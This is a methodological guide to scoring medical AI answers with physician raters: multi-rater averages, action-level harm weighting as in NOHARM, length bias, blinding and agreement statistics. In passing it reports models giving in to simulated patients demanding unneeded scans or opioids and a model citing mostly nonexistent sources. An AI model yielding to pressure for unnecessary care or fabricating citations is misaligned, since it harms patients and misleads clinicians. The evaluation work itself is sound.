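| Very Poor (5) | 11.3% | 6.0% |

Gemini had fewer Poor plans than the physicians but almost twice as many Very Poor ones. If a Poor plan were worth 40 points instead of 25, with the other values unchanged, the physicians would score slightly higher than Gemini. Nothing in the data shows which point values are right. A study can still use the converted score as a summary if it also reports the full distribution, as the Polish team did, and states the share of answers in the worst categories.

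### What a top average from three raters means

Counting only the answers with a perfect average across several raters can also understate how often each rater gave top marks. The COPD study's 57.25% for scientific correctness, for example, includes only answers that all three physicians scored 3, so each physician may have given that score far more often.

All three physicians gave a 3 to 57.25% of the answers, but each may have given a 3 more often, depending on how much their objections overlapped. If they always objected to the same answers, each gave a 3 to 57.25% of them. If their marks were independent and each gave a 3 with the same probability p, then p³ = 0.5725, and p is 0.83. The published figure therefore fits individual rates from about 57% to 83%, provided that the three physicians were equally strict and did not tend to object to different answers. The table shows the same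 calculation for every domain.

| Domain | All three gave a 3 | Each rater's rate if marks always coincide | Each rater's rate if marks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific correctness | 57.25% | 57% | 83% |
| Comprehension, retrieval and reasoning | 74.75% | 75% | 91% |
| Content | 27.25% | 27% | 65% |
| Bias | 82.25% | 82% | 94% |

The range is widest for content, the domain in which ChatGPT appeared to do worst. If the physicians were equally strict, each may have found anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds of the answers complete and appropriate. If they were not, the range for any one of them is wider. For example, two could have given every answer a 3 while the third gave a 3 to 57.25% of them.

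Adding raters lowers the share of answers with a perfect average score, even if the answers stay the same. If independent raters each give the top mark of 3 to 83% of answers, the share of perfect averages is 83% with one rater, 69% with two, 57% with three and 39% with five. The same model would look much worse in a study with five physicians than in a study with one. Counting the answers to which at least two of three physicians gave a 3 would give 92% for the same marks. Percentages of top scores are comparable between studies only if the studies used the same number of raters and the same rule for combining their marks.

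Averages below the top mark are ambiguous too. Marks of 3, 3 and 1 have the same mean, 2.33, as marks of 3, 2 and 2. In the content domain, the first set could mean that one physician saw harmful advice, and the second that two physicians found a minor detail missing. It is better to publish each physician's marks separately, or at least each one's share of top marks, along with the number of answers that received the lowest mark from at least one physician.

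## Scoring harm, omissions and unnecessary care

An average score can also hide a dangerous fault in a single answer. If all criteria count equally, a plan that meets nine of ten scores 90%, whether it omits a flu vaccination or the emergency referral that would have saved the patient's life.

Scoring often doesn't penalize needless advice, as with the Swedish answer keys. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 cases with physician-written criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 800 to 2,500, and both models' scores rose with length.

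Answers earn points for the criteria they cover, not for their length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compares six sets of answers, three of them more than twice as long as the others. The long and short sets had almost the same average score. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher because they covered more of the criteria.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test built on clinicians' conversations with AI, adjusts scores for response length. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), it deducts 2.94 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below that. The adjustment can reverse a ranking. In *MeditronFO* (2026), one medically trained model led Google's MedGemma-27B by 1.4 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 2.2 afterwards.

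Length is a crude measure of unnecessary care. An answer would lose only 0.06 points for ordering a needless CT scan, which takes about 20 characters, but 1.5 points for 500 characters of clear advice on when to come back. A better scheme would score each action separately and penalize the needless scan itself.

### Kinds of error

An error of commission is a recommendation that the answer should not contain, and an error of omission is a needed recommendation that it leaves out. Over-testing and over-treatment are both errors of commission, but in general practice they should be counted separately. For the 38-year-old teacher with a two-week cough, a chest CT would be over-testing and the antibiotics she asks for would be over-treatment, which Li and colleagues also found in GPBench. An answer can also rate urgency too high or too low. Sending the teacher to an emergency department would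 waste her day, and giving a man who coughs up blood a routine appointment next month could lead to his death.

The harm of unnecessary care is easy to underrate because it is often slow and invisible. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models for care they did not need. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for a CT scan but only 27.2% of requests for opioids. *SycoEval-EM* suggests this is because addiction and overdose are vivid in the models' training text, whereas the harms of a scan come later. Physicians who score answers may also underrate these delayed harms.

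Omissions need their own score because an answer can leave out needed advice without saying anything dangerous. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omission harm from 0 to 4 and commission harm from 0 to 3. A flat refusal to help gets 4 for omission and would get 0 for commission.

### NOHARM: scoring single actions

The most developed scheme of this kind is NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine). Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues published it in *First, do NOHARM*, a December 2025 preprint, and the figures below are from its 2026 revision. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who replies from the patient's record without seeing the patient. Three physicians chose 149 candidates from a database of 4,356 exchanges and altered details so that nobody could recognise the patients. Specialists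 reviewed these, and the final set has ten cases in each of ten specialties.

The team asked eight language models for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on every case, to find out what a doctor or model might propose. The models produced 17,278 suggestions, which a physician merged into 4,249 distinct actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action independently on a nine-point scale. In all, 29 physicians made 12,747 ratings.

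| Rating | Judgement | Error if the answer includes it | Error if the answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | None | Severe omission |
| 8 | Appropriate | None | Moderate omission |
| 7 | Appropriate | None | Mild omission |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild commission | None |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate commission | None |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe commission | None |

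An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Precision is the percentage of the answer's recommendations that the physicians rated appropriate, and recall is the percentage of the appropriate actions that the answer includes. In both, a mild action has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24, while uncertain actions have a weight of one-third. A partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, earns half credit.

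Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

The team also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. All of this potential harm came from omissions, so each of these cases had at least one action that all three physicians rated as severely harmful to omit. Every model did better, but the worst one reduced the rate of severe harm by only about a third.

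A small study could easily miss such errors. A model with a severe-error rate of 2.9% would have about a 40% chance of making no severe errors in 31 independent cases, the number of patients in the COPD study, and a 5% chance in 100 cases.

### Physicians and models together

Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional references, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional references. Even then, they scored below the leading models alone.

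The chat records suggest that this happened because physicians sent the assistant an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had added every GPT-5.4 suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because merging two plans almost always raises recall. Physicians may also have had good reasons to leave out a suggestion, such as waiting for one result before ordering the next test.

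The cases limit what NOHARM can show about general practice. They come from primary care, but each was puzzling enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, so they are unlike a routine visit for a cough. In puzzling cases like these, leaving something out is probably a more common danger than doing too much. Wu and colleagues also told raters to consider only medical harm to the patient, not cost or strain on the health service, so many wasteful actions fall in the uncertain range, where they count for little.

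### Harm and overburden in triage

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measured unnecessary care directly. The researchers asked whether a patient should manage at home, see a clinician in person, or have a test, referral or other medical resource. Three physicians from a panel of ten answered each case, and the majority's answer became the reference. The researchers then measured both harm (mainly failure to recommend care the patient needed) and overburden (unnecessary escalation).

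Most of the five models had higher overburden rates than the physicians, even though the most accurate, GPT-4o, was right on 91.7% of the decisions and the physicians on 90.5%. All five models are old by now, so the size of the overburden gap is weak evidence about current ones.

Llama-3.3-70B's high accuracy hid how often it recommended unnecessary visits, which can be roughly estimated from the published figures. It judged correctly whether a patient needed a visit in 89.5% of cases, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates among patients who did and did not need one, was only 0.686. The more common answer was right in about 85% of cases. If that answer was "yes", which is likely because two-thirds of the cases were examination-style vignettes, the model recommended a visit for about 98% of patients who needed one and about 61% of those who didn't. The same calculation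 for the physicians gives about 95% and 10%. The physicians had an advantage because each one's vote helped set the reference answer, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

Wording also changed the models' advice. When a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch, none of the five models recommended a test. When the researchers reworded the message to sound less certain, all five recommended one, though the physicians still saw no need for it. But a similar rewording led four of the five models to stop recommending a visit for a cancer patient with a week of painful swallowing.

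### Building an action list

A smaller study can use the same method. With 30 cases, 15 actions per case and three physicians, it needs 1,350 ratings, which can be reused for every model it tests. The list of actions should come from several doctors and several models, and it should include tempting mistakes and "wait and see". Urgency is easiest to score if actions with different time frames, such as "hospital today" and "clinic within a month", are rated separately.

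Models will recommend actions that nobody listed. NOHARM calculates precision only from recommendations that match its list, so an unlisted bad recommendation would not lower the score. Raters should review unlisted recommendations and add them to the list without knowing which model made them. They can also mark separately whether an action places an unnecessary burden on the patient or the practice, so that cost does not affect the harm rating.

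Next, the team has to decide when a missing action counts as an error. It is an omission if the question asked for a full plan, but leaving out treatment is not an error if the question asked only for the diagnosis. Some actions can also cover others, as when an emergency referral implies the tests the hospital will do. NOHARM's automated scorer often counted implied actions as missing, and Wu and colleagues accept that this was strict.

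Strict scoring penalizes doctors most because they write short notes. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 cases, more than half of them outside ordinary clinic work. Only 50.5% of the plans fully matched the guidance, but just 2.0% contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed sign of life-threatening illness. The researchers note that doctors spread tests over several visits and limit those with little value, whereas a model can list them all without penalty.

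An empty answer can also earn undeserved credit. Two of the ten criteria for the invented smoker were to order no needless tests and to start no unjustified steroid. An empty answer meets both and scores 20%. Scoring an empty answer in every case, as NOHARM did, shows how much of the score a model can earn by saying nothing.

Finally, some errors should override the total. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, an answer that contains any listed safety-critical error earns no points for that question. This prevents good advice on diet from offsetting a lethal dose, but it also means that one disputed judgement can reduce a score to zero. If a list has ten override criteria and a rater wrongly applies each one independently 1% of the time, nearly 10% of sound answers will score zero.

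Override criteria should therefore be few, specific and agreed in advance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions that automated raters overlook in clinical notes, offers a useful test for choosing them. An error is critical if leaving it uncorrected would plausibly lead a competent GP to act differently, or if it removes a safety net such as an allergy warning. When in doubt, the rater picks the lower grade.

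### Two answers with the same score

Suppose the invented smoker with COPD has also coughed up blood twice in the past month. His chest X-ray is clear, but that does not rule out lung cancer, so he needs an urgent referral. The table shows the ratings three physicians might agree on and the actions in two answers.

| Action | Rating | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer urgently for suspected lung cancer | 9 | No | Yes |
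| Offer help to stop smoking | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Start a long-acting bronchodilator | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Offer pulmonary rehabilitation | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Name the symptoms that should bring him back early | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Offer vaccination | 7 | Yes | No |
| Add an inhaled steroid without a clear reason | 3 | No | Yes |
| Prescribe antibiotics without signs of infection | 3 | No | Yes |
| Prescribe home oxygen at a saturation of 94% | 2 | No | Yes |

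A simple answer key with one point for each of the six appropriate actions gives both answers 5 out of 6 (83%), but action-level scoring distinguishes between them.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 1 | 0 |
| Errors of commission | 0 | 3 |
| Recall, NOHARM weights | 44% | 98% |
| Precision, NOHARM weights | 100% | 81% |
| F1, NOHARM weights | 61% | 88% |
| F1, all actions weighted equally | 91% | 71% |

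The six appropriate actions have a total weight of 43 (24 + 8 + 8 + 1 + 1 + 1). Answer A misses the one worth 24, so its recall is 19/43. Answer B misses only the vaccination and earns 42 points, but its three unwanted actions have a total weight of 10, so its precision is 42/52. Answer A would leave a possible cancer uninvestigated, and Answer B would over-treat the patient and give home oxygen to a smoker, which is a fire risk.

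The last two rows of the table rank the answers in opposite orders, so which answer is better depends only on the weights. An override rule for missed signs of cancer would reduce Answer A's score to zero. That seems right to me given the clinical stakes. There is also a practical reason for the rule, because a doctor can cross three items off Answer B, but nothing in Answer A shows that a referral is missing.

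### Risk tolerance and local resources

One objection is that these ratings are opinions. A cautious physician may want a scan that a colleague would skip, and a practice three hours from the nearest hospital cannot send patients there as readily as one across the road. In the example, if the physicians had rated home oxygen for a smoker 1 instead of 2, Answer B's F1 would fall from 88% to 76%, and an override rule could reduce it to zero as well.

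Wu and colleagues accept that harm ratings are subjective and that most of their raters worked in academic centres, but they argue that the physicians largely agreed. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings fell within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meet that definition, though they run from mild to severe harm, a 24-fold difference in weight. The 95.5% figure therefore shows agreement on whether to take an action more than on how much it matters. The ratings were identical or nearly so for 84% of the actions, which is stronger evidence of agreement.

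Requiring physicians to agree unanimously that an error is severe prevents one physician's overreaction from deciding the score, but it also misses some real dangers. If each of three physicians independently recognises a severe error 80% of the time, all three will recognise it only 51% of the time. A study can report the severe-error rate under both a unanimous and a majority rule to show how much the choice matters.

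The weights are also open to challenge. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values, but a stable ranking does not show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Scoring without weights still involves a judgement, because it counts every error as equally bad.

Recommended care varies by location, and the reference can include these differences. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical guide, and used the differences to write 731 cases with separate criteria for each edition. Seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 points lower on the international versions, and supplying the matching edition cut the gap to 5.4 points. A study for one practice should state in each case what is available, for example "the nearest CT scanner is 90 minutes away", and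 have physicians rate the actions for that setting.

Wu and colleagues say that their harm rates describe the chosen cases and do not forecast how often patients would come to harm. Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates, but only if they hold under reasonable changes to the ratings. If two models switch rank when the weight of a severe error falls from 24 to 10, the study has not shown which is safer.

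## Choosing, briefing and blinding the physicians who score

Harm ratings, like all scores in a vignette study, depend on the people who give them. Before anyone reads an answer, the team chooses its raters, agrees with them on what each mark means and decides what to hide from them. These steps do much to make the scores trustworthy.

### Who should score

General practitioners are the obvious raters for advice meant for general practice because they know, for example, how rarely a two-week cough needs a scan. But specialists may catch errors that a generalist misses. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians scored answers to 70 questions that a German drug information service had received, nearly all from doctors. Each question had one answer from the service's own physicians and one from ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5. The table shows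 how often each rater found a factual error.

| Rater's experience | Errors found in physicians' answers | Errors found in ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| 23 years, specialist in drug treatment | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The specialist found the most errors in both sets of answers, but the physician with four years of experience found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the one with one year. One person per level is too few to separate the effect of experience from personal habit. All three preferred the physicians' answer on at least 97% of the questions. A junior doctor can therefore tell which of two very different answers is better, but a study that counts errors needs at least one rater who knows the subject well.

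Raters also need to know the local rules. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, asked six senior British specialists to rate answers to diabetes patients' questions. Of the 23 safety concerns the raters explained in writing, 15 were about whether the patient was heavy enough under National Health Service rules to qualify for a GLP-1 drug, a treatment for diabetes and obesity. A rater from another country would probably have missed these problems.

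Most raters should practise where doctors will use the model, but not all in the same hospital, because colleagues share habits. For *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (2026), Kremer, Langballe and colleagues recruited three rheumatologists from three university hospitals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an assistant in Kenyan clinics, used an international panel of 108 physicians, including 29 from Kenya.

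Residents and students cost less and can check clear criteria, such as whether an answer names a follow-up date. Every rater should be able to decline a question. Philipp and colleagues' physicians did so more often when they found the question difficult.

Raters should not work for the developer or score cases or answers they wrote. The Polish study, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, kept the doctors who answered the cases apart from the physicians who judged them. Guo's six specialists both wrote and scored the human answers. None scored their own, but some were co-authors of the paper. All three of Krichevsky's raters were authors too. Krichevsky and colleagues reply that the work needed the raters' expertise and that leaving them off the paper would have been misleading. That justifies crediting the raters, but they still had an interest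 in the result. Having an outsider score some of the same answers would show whether that interest affected the scores.

### How many raters

If the reliability of one rater's scores is r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters:

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In Guo's study, the intraclass correlation for one specialist's overall quality score was 0.272. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.53 for the average of three specialists' scores, which matches the 0.529 that Guo and colleagues report. Reaching 0.75, a common target, would take eight specialists for overall quality and 32 for clinical accuracy, where the correlation for one specialist was only 0.087.

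Hiring 32 specialists is impractical, so a team with scores like these has to improve its scoring scheme. Arvidsson and colleagues used detailed answer keys and reached 0.92 for the average of two doctors, which corresponds to about 0.85 for one. The two studies used different questions and answers, which also affects the figure, but the gap is large enough that the keys probably account for much of it.

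A study that needs only a model's average score can use fewer scores per answer. Random disagreements largely cancel out over 400 answers, but if one rater scores all 400, that rater's severity does not. Six raters who each score a sixth of the answers therefore give a better estimate of the average than one who scores them all.

### Who scores which answer

Suppose a team has 400 answers and six raters.

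| Plan | Scores in total | Scores per rater | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater scores every answer | 2,400 | 400 | Agreement on every answer and each rater's severity |
| All six score a shared core of 60, and two score each of the rest | 1,040 | About 173 | Agreement and severity, less precisely |
| One rater per answer | 400 | About 67 | The average score, but not agreement |

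At three minutes per answer, the plans take each rater 20 hours, just under 9 hours and a little over 3 hours.

The COPD study, with three physicians, and *Confidence without consensus?*, in which eight urologists rated the same 60 research abstracts, both used the full plan. This plan suits small studies, but in larger ones the raters tire, and the team might spend the hours better on more patients.

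Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians rate a shared core of 200 sets of answers, and two physicians rate each of the other 3,600. This took 9,200 ratings, compared with 38,000 if everyone had rated everything. The team rotated the pairs, so the ratings outside the core can also be used to compare every rater with the others. If A had always worked with B, and C with D, those ratings could not show whether A was stricter than C. The tenth physician rated the sets on which a pair disagreed, which saved time but gave one person the deciding vote on every disputed answer outside the core.

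With one rater per answer, a low score can mean a poor answer or a strict rater. The Polish study had this problem, since four reviewers divided up the standalone models' answers and scored 104, 26, 15 and 5 cases. However, the same reviewer scored all four models on a given case, so a strict reviewer did not disadvantage any one model. Studies that compare models should do the same, however they assign raters.

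### Briefing and the practice round

Physicians can read the same instruction differently. Krichevsky's raters had to say whether an answer contained factually wrong information, but their comments showed that they sometimes counted missing information as an error. Guo's team clarified two of its six criteria for all the raters during the review. It told them to judge guideline adherence by good practice even if the answer cited no guideline, and not to mark an explanation down for lacking next steps if the question did not call for any. The advice was sensible, but scores from before and after it may not be comparable.

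A practice round would have exposed both problems. The raters receive written anchors with an example answer for each mark, including borderline ones, and independently score about 20 answers to cases outside the study. They compare marks and discuss the largest differences, and the team rewrites any anchor that raters understood differently. If the changes are large, the raters score a second set of new answers to test them. The team then keeps the scheme fixed and excludes the practice scores from the results.

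Physicians need less briefing when the scoring categories are simple. The rheumatologists in Kremer's study only had to label each diagnosis as identical to the correct one, plausible or different, and their kappa was 0.907 for the first diagnosis on each list. These categories work for a diagnosis but would be too crude for a treatment plan.

Raters can also drift, becoming stricter or more lenient as they go on. Guo's raters worked from November to February, long enough for this to happen. A team can detect drift by showing each rater some early answers again near the end, without telling them. If a rater gave 20 answers an average of 2.6 in the first week and gives the same ones 2.3 in the last, the rater has become stricter, and the team can have some of the later answers scored again.

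### Should raters confer?

Discussion among raters corrects plain oversights. If a rater approves amoxicillin because they missed the patient's penicillin allergy, a colleague can quickly point it out. Raters who talk also discover early that they disagree about what "appropriate" means.

When physicians discuss their scores, a junior doctor may defer to a senior one, or everyone may adopt the view of whoever speaks first. Agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence of how another physician would have scored the answers alone. Philipp's ten physicians had written guidelines with clinical examples but no joint practice or discussion, so their mean kappa of 0.612 shows how much they agreed with only written instructions.

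A good compromise is to let raters talk freely during the practice round and then have them score alone. Once everyone's marks are saved, they can meet again to settle serious disagreements, as long as the team keeps the original marks and calculates agreement from those.

### Common scoring biases

| Bias | What the rater does | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Marks lower than others throughout | A lower average than other raters give the same answers |
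| Central tendency | Avoids the ends of the scale | Middle marks even for answers that others find excellent or dangerous |
| Halo | Lets one quality colour the others | Nearly identical marks in every domain |
| Length or fluency | Rewards long or polished text | Padding an answer raises its score |
| Order | Judges an answer by those before it, or tires | Scores that change with position in the sequence |
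| Anchoring | Treats a text seen earlier as the standard | Sound answers that differ from the reference lose marks only if the rater has seen it |
| Prejudice about AI | Marks up or down for the supposed author | The same answer scores differently under another label |

Differences in how strictly raters score can be misleading, as Krichevsky's raters show. For quality of language, the specialist gave the physicians' answers a median of 4 out of 5 and ChatGPT's a 3, while the least experienced rater gave them 5 and 4. Both raters' medians were one point higher for the physicians, yet Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient, was −0.16 for the three raters, which is worse than chance. Statistical models can correct for a consistent difference in strictness like this one if the raters have scored some of the same answers.

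Physicians' tendency to choose middle scores matters most on short scales. If one of the three physicians in the COPD study had given every answer a 2, the share of answers with top marks from all three would have been zero.

A halo effect is harder to prove, because an answer that is good in one respect is often good in others. To test for it, a researcher can rewrite an answer in a brusque tone without changing the medical content and see whether its mark for correctness falls. Raters can limit the effect by scoring a whole batch of answers on one domain before starting the next domain, though they then have to read each answer several times.

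### Long answers

It has been hard to separate physicians' preference for long answers from a preference for good ones. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the clinical answers that won paired comparisons were systematically longer than the losers but no safer. *CLR-voyance* (2026) reports that raters of hospital cases chose the longer of two answers in 98.7% of decisive verdicts on spine patients and 77.9% on obesity patients. The spine raters took a median of 13 to 18 seconds per case and the obesity raters 35 to 55 seconds, so the faster group may have used length as a shortcut. But every pair included an answer from the same model, whose answers were exhaustive, and the raters may have liked their content. When that model was compared with GPT-5 on obesity cases, the longer answer won only 37% of the time.

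Statistical adjustment is a weak remedy for the effect of answer length on scores. Guo and colleagues found no link between word count and overall quality after adjusting for who wrote the answer. However, the model's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73, so there were probably few answers of similar length to compare. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of length in two models and used it to correct the scores of ten models, but they acknowledged that the correction did not remove the effect.

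An experiment can separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models as raters on pairs in which the longer answer added only filler and pairs in which it was more complete. A rater who cares about quality should prefer the longer answer only in the second kind of pair. Three of the models nearly always chose the more complete answer but also tended to prefer the padded one. The same test would work with physicians, and 20 padded answers hidden among the real ones would be enough to reveal a strong preference for length.

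Physicians can also miss faults in polished answers. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), a study at an Israeli hospital, found that about 65% of the sources cited by OpenAI's GPT-o1 did not exist. The physicians were no less satisfied with its answers than with those of OpenEvidence, a medical tool whose cited sources all existed.

### Order and anchoring

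Each rater needs a separate random order, because a mediocre answer looks better after a terrible one. *Confidence without consensus?* used one random sequence for all eight urologists. This kept versions of the same abstract apart, but if the last abstracts had scored badly, nobody could have told whether they were worse or the urologists were tired.

In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, the questions about each intensive-care scenario stayed in order so that the story made sense, while a computer shuffled the three answers to each question. For a care pathway, the team can likewise keep each patient's stages in order and shuffle the patients and the answers.

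Experiments clearly show anchoring, though in diagnosis rather than scoring. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was wrong in two cases. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of those cases, compared with 42% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors given a model's draft reply to a patient often kept advice that was "not completely wrong", even when it differed from their own practice.

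The reference answer can make a sound alternative look wrong to a rater, and the model's answer can make a questionable plan look normal. In Philipp's study, physicians saw the reference on the same screen as the answers. Hiding the reference would leave each rater to apply a private standard, so it is better to have raters write down their own diagnosis and plan for each case before they see either text. For some cases, the team can also withhold the reference from half the raters and compare their scores with those of the other half.

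### Experiments that changed only the author

Several teams have measured prejudice about AI by giving people identical advice under different labels. In Gaube's experiment, human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians were told it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower under the AI label. The less specialised physicians' ratings did not differ significantly, and the label did not affect either group's diagnostic accuracy.

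In a later experiment on X-ray advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians did the opposite and rated the advice higher when it was labelled as coming from AI. One difference is that all the advice in this experiment was correct. A team therefore cannot assume that its raters are biased against AI, nor can it adjust their scores by a standard amount.

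The results are more consistent among the public. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same replies to patients, labelled as the work of a physician, an AI or both. People rated the replies as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a physician, but just as easy to understand. The differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first of the two experiments.

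Physicians may also judge colleagues by the tools they use. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues had 276 clinicians assess a fictional physician who used no AI, relied on it or used it to check decisions. The clinicians saw the physician who relied on AI as less skilled, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism*. In studies of doctors working with an assistant, raters should therefore not know which plans were made with its help.

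Ben Shitrit and colleagues compared the scores physicians gave when they knew the source of the answers with those they gave when they didn't, and the median was 4 out of 5 both times. This is weak evidence that knowing the source doesn't affect scores, because only five physicians took part, the two rounds used different questions, and in the unblinded round the physicians had questioned the models themselves.

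### Hiding the source

Blinding means keeping raters from knowing who or what wrote an answer. At a minimum, this requires removing names and phrases such as "as an AI", giving every answer the same font and layout, and mixing answers from doctors and models in random order. In the COPD study, every answer came from ChatGPT, so any physician who knew the design also knew the source.

These steps are often not enough. Krichevsky's team took out revealing sentences, and the raters still recognised nearly every ChatGPT answer. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, shuffled a model's answers to questions about radiotherapy with those of three experts, and the raters could usually tell which answers were the model's. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, had more success blinding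 the 43 psychologists and psychotherapists who rated replies to readers of a newspaper advice column.

| Study | Difference in the texts | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Model's answers 2.4 times as long | 98.6% to 100% of the model's answers |
| Guo and colleagues | Model's answers 2.9 times as long | 87.5% of definite guesses |
| Dennstädt and colleagues | Model's answers 2.1 times as long | 72% of the model's answers, 78% of the experts' |
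| Franke Föyen and colleagues | Bullet points and other signs of AI writing removed | 45%, no better than chance |

Length is the most obvious clue to whether a model or a clinician wrote an answer, and asking for a certain length does not remove it. Guo's team suggested 150 to 250 words to the clinicians, who wrote 73 on average. Dennstädt's prompt asked the model to be very brief, but the model still wrote twice as much as the experts. A firm word limit for both the model and the clinicians works better. Alternatively, an editor who does no scoring can put all the answers into one format, with a clinician checking that the medical content hasn't changed. However, the raters then no longer judge the text a doctor would receive. If the length of the real answers matters, raters can score a sample of them unedited.

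Raters should say whether they think a person or a model wrote each answer, with "not sure" as an option. They should do this after scoring the answer, or preferably after scoring all of them, because asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues.

In the study by Franke Föyen and colleagues, clinicians gave 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality to answers they thought an expert had written and 2.93 to those they thought AI had written, though they rated the AI's actual answers at least as highly as the experts'. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts, but clinicians may also have guessed that an expert wrote an answer because they liked it. Ratings and guesses alone cannot show whether the guess or the opinion of the answer came first.

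### When the style gives the source away

Failed blinding does not by itself determine how well a model scores. Guo's specialists usually recognised the model and scored it above their colleagues, while Krichevsky's raters recognised ChatGPT and scored it lower. The studies used different generations of models and different tasks, so both verdicts may be right. Neither study shows how much the raters' opinion of AI raised or lowered the scores.

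One remedy is to tell raters less about the purpose of the study. The physicians who reviewed the Kenyan records did not know that an AI assistant was involved, so they had no reason to look for signs of one. This works if people wrote all the texts, as in that study, but raters who read a model's own prose may still guess that an AI was involved.

Specific criteria also leave less room for prejudice. A rater's feelings about AI can easily affect a mark for overall quality, but they are less likely to affect a judgement of whether an answer offers help to stop smoking. If raters will almost certainly recognize which answers came from a model, the team can base its main result on the criteria and treat the overall marks as secondary.

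The team can also measure its raters' bias for or against AI. It takes 40 answers that are not part of the main results and labels each one "general practitioner" for a random half of the raters and "AI" for the other half. Any consistent difference between the two sets of marks comes from the label, and its size indicates how far the main scores could have shifted if raters recognised who wrote an answer. The raters should do this last, and the team has to tell them afterwards that some of the labels were false.

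## Measuring agreement between physicians

When several physicians score the same answers separately, the team can calculate how closely their scores match. The result indicates how much a score depends on who gave it. If physicians often score the same answer differently, a gap of a few points between two models may come from the choice of raters.

Several measures of agreement are in common use, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores. A study that reports only one can look much better or worse than it is.

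### Agreement on categories

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two physicians gave the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Suppose two physicians each accept 90% of answers at random. On average, they will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

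The expected agreement is the share of answers on which the two physicians would agree if each accepted answers at their own usual rate but chose which ones to accept at random. For the pair above, it is 82%. If two physicians with those rates agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Most of the other measures have the same form and differ in how they estimate agreement by chance. In the table, Q is the number of categories, and a category's share is the proportion of all marks that fall into it.

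| Measure | Formula | Agreement or disagreement expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Matching pairs of marks / all pairs | Not considered |
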